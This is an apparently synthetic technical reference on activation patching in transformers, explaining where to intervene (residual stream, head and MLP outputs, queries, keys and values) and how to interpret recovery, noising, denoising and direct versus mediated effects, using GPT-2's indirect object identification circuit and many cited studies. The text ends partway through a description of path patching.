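# Choosing where to intervene in activation patching: the residual stream, component outputs, or queries, keys and values

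## What is activation patching, and what can it replace?

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal values of a neural network a behaviour depends on. An experimenter runs the network on one input and stores an internal value. They then run it on a second input, overwrite the corresponding value with the stored one, and measure how the output changes. Researchers use the method mostly on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network does in terms of its parts. Researchers also call it, or close variants of it, causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

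Before patching, the experimenter has to choose which value to overwrite. This value is called the patch's site. A transformer computes many possible sites, ranging from a vector that holds everything the model has computed about a word so far to a single number inside one component. The choice matters enough that *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal interpretability, sorts the field's work by the kind of unit researchers intervene on.

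### The procedure

The running example is indirect object identification, a small grammatical task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, performs this task. They attributed most of the behavior to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still test patching methods on it because they know this circuit better than almost any other.

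A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The measure for this task is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

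The experiment also needs a matched prompt on which the behaviour disappears. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence but replaced its names with three unrelated random ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar and the number of tokens stay the same, so each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Because no name repeats, the model cannot infer the recipient. The experimenter still measures "Mary" minus "John" on this prompt. Since neither name occurs in it, the difference should average near zero.

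The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt (Mary and John), store its internal values, and record the logit difference.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt (Alice, Bob and Charlie) and record the logit difference.
3. Choose a site: a kind of value, a layer, a token position and, where relevant, a head.
4. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the site, overwrite the value there with the one from the clean run, and let everything afterwards compute from the new value.
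5. Compare the logit difference of this patched run with the other two, and repeat for every site of interest.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the gap between the clean and the corrupted run, which this reference calls recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

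If the clean run scores 3.56, the corrupted run 0 and the patched run 0.89, recovery is 0.25. A patch with no effect gives 0, and one that restores the clean score gives 1. Recovery can also be negative, if the patch pushes the model towards "John", or above 1, if the patched score exceeds the clean score.

The procedure has changed little since then, but the models have grown. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses the same clean run, patched run and recovery on models that take images as well as text. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patches all 1,152 heads in the language part of one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, one head at a time on 200 pairs of inputs. It then turns to queries, keys and values, which the next pages define.

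Every activation patching result depends on two choices, one of which is how to measure the patch's effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference because it doesn't change when a component raises both names' logits equally, and because the model computes its logits largely by addition. Probabilities can distort a component's effect, since adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, a patch that merely damages the model can increase the logit difference by lowering the wrong name's logit, which looks like a partial repair, so they advise checking the two logits separately as well.

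The experimenter must also choose the corrupted prompt, because patching can only reveal components whose values differ between the two prompts. If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", as Zhang and Nanda did, both prompts still contain a repeated name. A head that detects only the repetition would have the same output in both runs, so patching it would do nothing, however much the model relies on it. If the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead, no name is repeated, and patching can reveal the head. The older technique of ablation, which overwrites a value with zeros, has the opposite problem because it removes all the information the value carried, even the information that the text is an English sentence.

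### Denoising and noising

Steps 1 to 5 write clean values into a corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether a value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising writes corrupted values into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour persists without the clean value. The natural score for noising is the share of the gap that the patch opens, $(LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}})/(LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}})$.

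Denoising and noising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. If component C needs the right signal from both A and B to produce the right answer, denoising only one of them has no effect because the other is still corrupted. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. If C needs the right signal from only one of them, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising either one has no effect because the other still supplies the signal. Real models contain both arrangements. Heads that depend on earlier heads behave like the first, and redundant heads behave like the second.

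An activation stored from layer 9 of the clean run already reflects what layers 0 to 8 computed from the clean prompt. Patching it into the corrupted run (denoising) can therefore restore the answer while every earlier component in that run stays corrupted. This means recovery can be high at one site even when the answer depends on a long chain of earlier components that the patch left unchanged.

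How much the direction matters depends on the prompts. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the name task, once by denoising and once by noising. The two rankings correlated at 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but at 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. They prove that the gap between a component's denoising and noising scores equals an interaction, the part of its measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

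### One transformer layer, site by site

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every token position, it keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as the embedding, which is the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. Each layer then adds to it twice, first the outputs of the attention heads and then the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that works on each position separately.

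Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer. Leaving out constant bias terms, one head computes the following, in the notation of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, with normalisation and scaling added:

$$n_i = \text{LN}(x_i), \qquad q_i = W_Q n_i, \qquad k_i = W_K n_i, \qquad v_i = W_V n_i$$

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i$$

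LN is layer normalisation, which centres the vector and rescales it to a standard size. Three learned matrices turn the normalised vector into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score for how well the two match. The softmax converts the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. The head uses these weights to average the values, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns the average back into a vector of 768 numbers.

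The layer then adds up the outputs of its heads and applies the MLP:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i, \qquad m_i = \text{MLP}\big(\text{LN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})\big), \qquad x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + m_i$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get the logits. An experimenter can patch at any point in this computation.

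| Site | What it contains | What computes it | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the layer, $x_i$ | 768 numbers: the embedding plus every earlier output at this position | The embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs | The layer's first normalisation; the sum $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ |
| Normalised input, $n_i$ | The same vector, centred and rescaled | Layer normalisation | The query, key and value matrices of every head in the layer |
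| Query, $q_i$ | 64 numbers that set which keys match at position $i$ | $W_Q$ | The head's scores for position $i$ only |
| Key, $k_j$ | 64 numbers that set which queries position $j$ matches | $W_K$ | The head's scores for position $j$ and all later positions |
| Value, $v_j$ | 64 numbers that the head copies from position $j$ | $W_V$ | The head's weighted sums at position $j$ and all later positions |
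| Attention pattern, $A_{ij}$ | One weight for each pair of positions | Softmax over query–key scores | The head's weighted sums |
| Weighted values, $r_i$ | 64 numbers: the average of the values | The pattern and the values | $W_O$ |
| Head output, $h_i$ | 768 numbers that one head adds to the stream | $W_O$ | The sum $x_i^{\text{mid}}$, and through it everything later |
| Attention output, $\sum h_i$ | The sum of the layer's 12 head outputs | All heads of the layer | The sum $x_i^{\text{mid}}$, and through it everything later |
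| Stream after attention, $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ | 768 numbers: $x_i$ plus the attention output | Addition | The second normalisation; the sum $x_i^{\text{out}}$ |
| MLP hidden activations | 3,072 numbers, one per neuron | The MLP's first matrix and its nonlinearity | The MLP's second matrix |
| MLP output, $m_i$ | 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the stream | The MLP's second matrix | The sum $x_i^{\text{out}}$, and through it everything later |
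| Stream leaving the layer, $x_i^{\text{out}}$ | 768 numbers: everything so far at this position | Addition | The next layer, or the final normalisation and unembedding |

The last column helps explain why patches to similar sites can have different effects. A head's queries, keys and values are all vectors of 64 numbers, but a query patch at one position changes the head's output only at that position, while a key or value patch can also change the output at every later position. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so a patch to an MLP output at "Mary" can affect the prediction at the end of the sentence only if a head in a later layer carries the change there.

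Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of the embedding and all the outputs so far, as Elhage and colleagues stress. Reading from the stream is not linear, however, because normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector. The weight of one component's output therefore depends on what the other components have added.

Some models depart from this layout, which changes what a patch does. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP take the same input in parallel, so a patch to a head cannot affect the MLP in the same layer. In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a patch to a shared key affects every head in the group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching the weighted values $r_i$, which each head computes separately.

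TransformerLens, a library for this kind of experiment, names each point where a user can read or overwrite a value. Its documentation page *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the name `attn.hook_out` twice, once for the attention output and once for the stream after attention. The first is what a single layer's heads contribute and the second is the entire stream, but both have the same shape, so confusing them raises no error. A user can check which one the library returns by subtracting $x_i$ from $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ and comparing the result with the stored value.

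### Total, direct and mediated effects

Overwriting a head's output changes the final logits by several routes. The new output stays in the residual stream and reaches the unembedding directly. Later heads and MLPs also read it, which changes what they add to the stream.

The total effect of patching a component is the whole change in the model's output. An ordinary activation patch measures this effect because it lets everything later in the model respond. The direct effect is the part of the change that reaches the model's output without passing through later components. To measure it, an experimenter changes the component's output and holds every later head and MLP at the value it had before the patch. The mediated effect, which many papers call the indirect effect, is the part that passes through later components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the three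 effects this way.

Wang and colleagues define a direct route slightly differently. Their technique, path patching, changes only the connection from one component to a chosen receiver. They count a route as direct if it avoids other attention heads, even if it runs through an MLP.

A more serious confusion comes from statistics. Causal mediation analysis asks how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In the standard example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's direct effect is the part that does not pass through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this framework to language models, with an edit to the prompt as the treatment and single neurons or the attention patterns of heads as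 the mediators. In that paper, "direct effect" therefore means the part of the edit's effect that does not pass through the component.

Their study of gender bias illustrates each term. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For the natural direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the mediator at its "nurse" value. For the natural indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the mediator its "man" value, which is activation patching.

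| What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed | Name in mediation analysis | Name here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Nothing | Total effect of the treatment | Gap between the two unpatched runs |
| The prompt | The component | Natural direct effect | Effect through the bypass |
| The component | The prompt | Natural indirect effect | Total effect of the patch |
| The component | The prompt and all later components | A path-specific effect | Direct effect of the component |

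The bypass is everything that carries information past the patched component, mainly the rest of the residual stream. One research group calls the measurement in the third row an "indirect effect", and another calls it a "total effect". This reference uses the names in the last column and notes where a source uses "direct effect" in the mediation sense, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues do. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also reserve "natural indirect effect" for noising and call the denoising quantity the "pure indirect effect". By that convention, Vig and colleagues measured the pure indirect effect.

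### Parts and wholes

Vig and colleagues also ran an early test of whether the effects of small patches add up to the effect of a large one. The effects of attention heads in the GPT-2 family nearly added up. On one dataset, their sum differed from the effect of patching all heads together by 0.7% to 11.3%. The test also covered neurons, defined here as single coordinates of the vector at the profession word, and their effects were far from adding up. In GPT-2 small, the separate neuron effects summed to 4.0, while patching all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3.

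Much of that contrast may come from the measure, because a ratio of probabilities grows exponentially with the logit difference. If many small patches each shifted the logits a little and the shifts added up, a joint effect of 112.3 would correspond to individual effects that sum to roughly 4.7, the natural logarithm of 113.3. The comparison is rough, since the published figures average over many prompts and count neurons from every layer.

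The mismatch remains when the effect is measured by the logit difference, which avoids this objection. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the name task. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68, and the larger patch lowered it less than the smaller one on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

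The sites in the table are nested in much the same way. The stream leaving a layer is the sum of all the component outputs before it, and a head's output is a function of its queries, keys and values. But patching the whole does not always have the combined effect of patching its parts, so choosing a site involves more than choosing a resolution. An experimenter has to know what a patch at each site measures and why patches at two sites can give different results.

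## What does patching the residual stream measure?

The residual stream at a token position is a running sum of the embedding and every earlier output at that position, so patching it changes all of these terms at once. In GPT-2 small, patching the stream that enters layer 9 replaces the embedding and the outputs of 108 heads and nine MLPs at that position. Every head and MLP from layer 9 onwards then computes from the new vector, so the patch measures a total effect.

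A large effect from patching the residual stream shows that the patched position holds information that differs between the two prompts, and that later layers use it. It doesn't show which component produced the information, or whether the model computed it at this position or copied it from another. The patch replaces the sum of all earlier outputs, so the result at layer 9 is the same whether a head in layer 2 or an MLP in layer 8 wrote the decisive information.

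A small effect is harder to interpret, because the position may still hold information that later layers no longer read. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) copied the residual stream at the name tokens from a clean prompt into a corrupted prompt with the names swapped. Recovery was 0.93 after layer 12 and 0.90 after layer 15, then fell to 0.56 after layer 16, 0.17 after layer 20 and about 0 after layer 24. Patching the names together with the description and marker tokens restored at least 0.86 at every layer. Patching the descriptions alone restored nothing, so the information had most likely moved to the markers by the time patching the names stopped having an effect.

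### Limiting cases

The architecture determines the result of some residual patches in advance. The following cases assume two prompts of equal length and a model with causal attention.

| Position patched | Depth | Recovery | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | Any | 1 | Later layers have no other input |
| Final position | After the last layer | 1 | The model computes the next token's logits from this vector alone |
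| Any other position | After the last layer | 0 | Nothing reads it when predicting the next token |
| A token that both prompts share | Entering layer 0 | 0 | The two embeddings are identical |
| The only token that differs | Entering layer 0 | 1 | The patch turns one prompt into the other |
| Any token before the first difference | Any | 0 | Attention only looks backwards, so the two streams are identical |

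None of these results is evidence of how a particular model works. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables, patched the full stream after each layer and recovered about 100% at every layer. The paper describes this as consistent with a highly distributed representation, but a model that kept all the relevant information in one position would give the same result. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids the problem by patching the stream only at the last token before the model makes its choice. An all-position patch is still useful for testing the code, since any output other than the source run's means something is wrong.

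The final position is the most common place to patch. If both prompts end with the same token, recovery there is always 0 at the start of the first layer and 1 after the last, so only the values in between are informative. High recovery in the last few layers may mean only that the source run had already computed its answer.

Copying the answer in this way also works for only one token. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the final-position stream at the last layer to make models call a different tool. They added a vector instead of copying one, but their edit also set only the first output token, and the model computed later tokens from the unedited prompt. Four of their 15 tools had names that began with "get". When they steered a weather request towards `get_news`, the edit produced "get", which the model would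 have written anyway, and the model then completed the name as `get_weather`. Because of such shared beginnings, at most 165 of the 210 possible switches between tools could succeed.

Most experiments patch a single position in a middle layer and leave the other positions unchanged. Later layers can still read corrupted information from those positions, including anything copied from the patched position in earlier layers. Patching the other positions too is one way to see how much of this information they carry. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) defines two patches for addition problems. One copies the stream at the last token and the other copies it at every token except the last, and a patch succeeds only if the model outputs the source prompt's sum. Together they cover every position, so comparing them layer by layer shows where the answer stops depending on the earlier tokens.

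*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tracks how information moves between token positions in a Llama model that adds an offset to a weekday, month or hour. In the weekday task, the offset reaches the last token at layer 15. Patching the weekday at its own token has no effect after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that a head in layer 18 copies the weekday to the last token. But residual patching never isolates the weekday at the last token, because the offset is already there when the weekday arrives, and replacing the whole vector replaces both.

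### Start, middle and end of a layer

An experimenter can patch the residual stream as it enters a layer, between attention and the MLP, or as it leaves. The end of one layer is the start of the next, so two papers can give the same site layer numbers that differ by one. A patch at the start of a layer changes what that layer's heads compute from, while a patch in the middle comes after the heads have run on the original vector and brings in the attention output from the source run.

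Patching the middle of a layer, by contrast, gives the same result as patching the end when the patch replaces the whole vector. The MLP between them works on each position separately, so if its input at a position equals the source run's, its output does too. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *The Key Handoff* that the difference between the two patches' effects is therefore exactly zero, even if the MLP does all of the layer's computation.

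It follows that the change in recovery from one layer to the next can't be the layer's contribution. Take the final position, and let $y$ be the source run's stream entering the layer. Write $a(y; C)$ for the summed head outputs at that position when the other positions hold the streams $C$. The two patches leave these vectors after attention:

$$\text{patch at the start:}\quad y + a(y;\, C_{\text{target}})$$

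$$\text{patch at the end:}\quad y + a(y;\, C_{\text{source}})$$

The same later computation follows in both cases, so the two results differ only because the heads read from different contexts. The change between layers measures how much it matters that this layer's attention reads the source prompt's other tokens instead of the target's. A head that reads only from its own position, or from tokens before the prompts diverge, adds nothing to the change, even if the answer depends heavily on that head. At earlier positions, the results also differ because later tokens can read the patched position's new keys and values in this layer only if the patch is made at the start of the layer.

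A jump in recovery is still useful for narrowing the search to a particular layer. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, found that recovery at the last token rose from 0.09 to 0.55 at layer 20. The study then patched each head in that layer separately, and patched the layer's whole attention output for comparison.

### Combining one prompt's request with another's context

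The fixed ends of the final-position curve don't show what the stream contains at the layers in between. Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied this in *Look Before You Leap*, using prompts that contain a context and a request. For example, the source prompt might contain a story set in Valencia and a request for the city, while the target prompt contains a story about Bob in Paris and a request for the character's name. They copied the stream at the last token from source to target, one layer at a time.

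In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the effect of a patch depended on its layer. Patches before layer 13 did not change the model's answer, "Bob". Patches at layers 15 and 16 made it answer "Paris", as accurately as the unpatched model answers ordinary questions. Patches after layer 27 made it give the source prompt's answer, "Valencia", with more than 80% of the probability it normally gives a correct answer.

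"Paris" isn't the right answer to either prompt, so the middle-layer patch can't have copied an answer. The vector must have carried the request in a form that later layers could apply to a different story. Using three possible answers makes this visible, whereas measuring only the source prompt's answer would have made these layers seem to have no effect.

Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment on 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, with tasks from 15 datasets in six domains, including translation, factual recall and code. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task where the model was right more than 70% of the time, and averaged the results over 100 random pairs of prompts for each. In 98 of the 106, patching the best layer gave the combined answer at least 70% of the normal probability. The effect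 held even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. The main exception was an abstract pattern-copying task in large models.

When only the last token was patched, the success of the combined answer in Pythia-2.8b jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suggest that the model mostly works out the request in earlier layers, at the tokens of the question, and that attention then carries the result to the last token. If so, the jump shows where the result reaches the last token, not where the model works out the request. The experiment can't test whether that work happens earlier at the question's tokens, because it didn't patch them.

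They also checked whether the patched model produces its answer the way it does on an ordinary prompt that joins the target's story to the source's question. The late components' direct effects and attention patterns were similar, with average differences below 12%. Copying attention patterns alone had a much smaller effect than patching the residual stream. When the source asked for a character's name and the target asked for the season, the residual patch gave the name a probability of 0.69. Setting every head's attention to the story to its values from the ordinary prompt gave the name a probability of only 0.14. The residual stream therefore also carried something that the late MLPs depended on.

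The individual components were far less stable than the stages. On average, only 18% of the components with large direct effects were the same from one prompt to another, compared with 83% when only the corrupted prompts varied. Some heads helped only when the model had to retrieve a particular city, such as Cusco. A residual patch gives a consistent result here because it doesn't depend on which heads retrieve the city.

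*How VLMs Plan What's Next* reports the same order of stages in a newer model. Patching the residual stream transferred a request in earlier layers, then a pointer to the chosen item, and the answer itself only from layer 30.

### The running example, layer by layer and token by token

A sweep over all positions shows where information is stored before it reaches the end of the prompt. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran one on the name task in GPT-2 small as part of a five-stage method for testing claims about a model's internal features. The clean and corrupted prompts differed only in their pair of names. Munigety patched the stream at the start of each of the 12 layers and at each of 15 token positions, 180 sites in total, and averaged recovery over 30 prompt pairs.

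Three positions stood out. Recovery was positive at the recipient's name ("Mary") throughout the network. At the repeated name ("John"), it was strongly negative in early layers and faded by the middle layers. At the final token, the effect did not become strong until layers 10 and 11.

Munigety interprets the negative values as a sign of the heads that suppress the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues had found. In the first layer, however, there is a simpler explanation, because a patch there amounts to editing the prompt. If the corrupted prompt names Alice and Bob, copying in the clean stream at a "John" token produces a prompt that contains "John" but not "Mary". Any model that tends to predict names it has just read will score "John" higher, which makes the logit difference negative. The fading in later layers fits the suppression account, but it would also occur if heads had already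 copied the relevant information from that token, as at the name tokens in *Deneb-Vritra*.

The late effect at the final token is easier to connect to particular heads. Because the sweep patched the start of each layer, the vector entering layer 10 includes what layer 9 wrote. Munigety then patched the weighted values of single heads at the final token. Patching head 9 of layer 9 alone gave a recovery of 1.02, compared with 0.32 for head 6 of layer 9 and 0.11 for head 0 of layer 10. Head 7 of layer 10 had the opposite effect, with a recovery of −0.54. The residual sweep could not have shown this opposition because it measured only the heads' combined output.

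### Splitting a whole-stream patch

When a residual patch works, the patched vector can affect the output through the heads of the next attention layer or by bypassing them in the stream. Kale and colleagues measured the two routes separately in hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with recurrent layers that carry a running memory of the text.

The task requires two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first find "Alice" and then use that name to find "garden". The paper calls the intermediate name a "key", which is different from the key vector of an attention head. The actual prompts listed 17 facts, with arbitrary codes and numbers instead of people and places.

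The researchers copied the residual stream at the final token from one prompt into another whose facts put Alice somewhere else. If the vector carried the source run's answer, the model should name the place from the source prompt. If it carried the intermediate name, Alice, the model should name her place in the target prompt. If it carried only the relevant fact's position in the list, the model should name the place in the fact at that position in the target prompt.

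Granite-H is a 40-layer hybrid model with four attention layers, the last of which is layer 35, with 32 heads. Kale and colleagues found that the residual stream entering layer 35 mainly carried the intermediate name. They scored each patch as the change in the predicted answer's logit minus the average change in the logits of two alternatives. To measure "mapping selectivity", they kept the source vector fixed and varied the facts in the target prompt. To measure "key selectivity", they kept the target prompt fixed and varied the intermediate name in the source prompt. They averaged both scores over 200 sets of prompts.

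| What enters the target run at layer 35 | Mapping selectivity | Key selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source stream | 1.44 | 1.09 |
| Only the resulting changes in all 32 heads | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Only the resulting changes in the top eight heads | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| The source stream, with all heads held at their target outputs | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| The source stream, with all heads held at their source outputs | 0.06 | −0.36 |

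To get the second and third rows, the researchers recorded how the residual patch changed each head's output, then added only those changes to an unpatched run. The top eight heads, chosen on separate examples, reproduced 69% of the whole-stream effect on mapping selectivity and 75% of the effect on key selectivity. They did better than all 255 random sets of eight. The other 24 heads alone produced 0.52 and 0.41, so the effect was not confined to the top eight.

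The fourth row shows the effect of the other route, in which the new stream bypasses the heads. With every head held at its original output, almost none of the effect remained. Adding the changes in all 32 heads to this run reproduces the whole-stream patch with zero error, because the stream after attention is a sum. The scores need not add up in the same way, although here they nearly do.

The bottom row shows how much the result can change between two neighbouring residual sites. Holding the heads at their source outputs makes the stream after attention identical to the source run's, so it is equivalent to patching the middle of the layer instead of the start. This changed key selectivity from 1.09 to −0.36. Before the attention step, the vector held a name that the heads could still look up in the target's facts. After it, the heads had already done the lookup, so the patch brought in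 a result from the source prompt.

The intermediate name was still present in the stream after the main lookup, but the remaining layers could do less with it. In all 12 models that Kale and colleagues tested, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the stream) could still identify the name in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

How much of the effect travels past one layer's heads depends partly on the layers that follow. In Nemotron-H, another hybrid, the top eight heads of the last attention layer carried 98% to 104% of the effect, and almost none of it remained when all heads were held fixed. In Nemotron-3 Nano, 36% to 39% remained, because a later attention layer could still look up the name.

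### Models with several residual streams

Some large models released in 2026 no longer have a single residual stream. They use hyper-connections, which give each token several parallel streams. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, introduced a more stable version of the design at the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, gives the update for one layer as

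$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

Here $X_\ell$ stacks the streams at one token. The weights in $A_\ell$ combine them into a single input vector for the attention or MLP step $F_\ell$. The weights in $C_\ell$ spread the step's output over the streams, and the matrix $B_\ell$ mixes the streams as they pass to the next layer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another such model, with four streams.

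Patching all the streams at a token together corresponds to an ordinary residual patch, and the limiting cases still hold. Patching only one stream creates a new kind of bypass, because the others carry information past the patch at the same token. It can also change how the model reads the unpatched streams. In DeepSeek-V4, $A_\ell$, $B_\ell$ and $C_\ell$ depend partly on the contents of all the streams, so patching one alters the weights for the rest. The experimenter therefore has to choose whether to let the model recompute these weights or hold them at their original values.

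In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters. They patched one stream at a time between prompts that differed in one word, and measured the change in the model's whole output distribution. Streams 0 and 2 had larger effects than streams 1 and 3. They also set two streams to zero, then restored one of them while holding the mixing weights fixed. After they removed streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage and restoring stream 2 undid 75%. After they removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% and restoring stream 1 undid 67%. The streams in each pair held similar representations, so similarity alone wasn't enough to determine how much the model relied on each.

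Results from a small model may not carry over to a large one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, note that earlier work found one dominant stream in models with 120 and 360 million parameters. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, they found that a typical attention or MLP step uses about two of the four streams, and that the dominant streams change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominate what the model reads at 32 of the 44 steps in layers 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 dominate at 36 of the 42 steps in layers 22 to 42.

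Mixing between the streams also changes with depth. When Zhao and colleagues switched it off in layers 22 to 42, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 1.9%, compared with 41% when they switched it off in layers 0 to 21. Zhao and colleagues altered the connections between streams and did not copy values between prompts, so their results show which streams the model uses but not what each one holds. They do suggest that a single-stream sweep could mislead. The effect of patching stream 0 could fade around layer 22 because later layers mostly read streams 2 and 3, even if those streams had already picked up the same information.

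## What does patching the output of a head or an MLP measure?

Patching a component output replaces one of the vectors that add up to the residual stream and leaves the rest of the sum as it was in the target run. If an experimenter patches one head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the stream after attention still contains 129 other terms from the target run (the embedding and the outputs of 119 heads and nine MLPs), which are called the bypass.

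The total effect of the patch has a direct and a mediated part. Let $\delta$ be the component's source output minus its target output. For a patch at the final position, the last residual vector changes by

$$\Delta x^{\text{final}} = \delta + \sum_{c} \Delta o_c$$

where the sum runs over all later heads and MLPs, and $\Delta o_c$ is the resulting change in what component $c$ adds at the final position. The term $\delta$ produces the direct effect and the sum produces the mediated effect. For a patch at any earlier position, such as an MLP output at "Mary", the $\delta$ term is missing and the whole effect is mediated.

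The two parts add up exactly in the logits only if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* and found that patching one component barely changed this scale, because the last layers contribute most of the final vector's size. They warn that treating the scale as fixed can fail when an experimenter sets a late component's output to zero.

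A small network shows why the mediated part is harder to interpret. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use one with two layers and a residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The output of $f_0$ appears twice, once inside $f_1$ and once on its own. Suppose $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, and $x$ is 1 in the target run and 2 in the source run. Patching $f_0$ raises its output from 2 to 4, so the direct effect is 2 and the effect mediated by $f_1$ is $(4+1)^2 - (2+1)^2 = 16$. With the two runs swapped, the direct effect is −2 and the mediated effect is $(2+2)^2 - (4+2)^2 = -20$. Only the mediated effect changes in size, because $f_1$ also receives $x$ through the bypass. Interactions of this kind make denoising and noising scores differ.

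### Before and after the output matrix

"The output of a head" can refer to the weighted values $r_i$ or to $h_i$, the longer vector that $W_O$ produces from them. Wang and colleagues use $h_i$, while *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of which heads a model needs for long documents, uses $r_i$.

Patching $r_i$ has the same effect as patching $h_i$ if the patch replaces the whole vector. $W_O$ is a fixed matrix and $r_i$ is used nowhere else, so copying $r_i$ from the source run reproduces that run's $h_i$ exactly. Storing $r_i$ takes a twelfth of the memory required for $h_i$. Likewise, patching an MLP's output is equivalent to patching all of its hidden activations after the nonlinearity.

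The choice between $r_i$ and $h_i$ does matter when a patch copies only some of the numbers. Copying ten of the 64 numbers in $r_i$ moves $h_i$ along ten fixed directions that the head can write to, but copying ten of the 768 numbers in $h_i$ will usually produce a vector that the head could never write.

The choice between the two points also matters when the model applies an operation between them that depends on the input. In the hybrid models that Tan and colleagues build, a gate computed from the input scales the output of some heads. Patching before the gate keeps the target run's gate, while patching after it also brings in the source run's gate.

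### Path patching

Wang and colleagues used path patching, a five-step procedure, to measure how one component, the sender, affects chosen receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final residual stream. They used path patching for noising on the name task, taking the sender's corrupted activations from a prompt with three unrelated names.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
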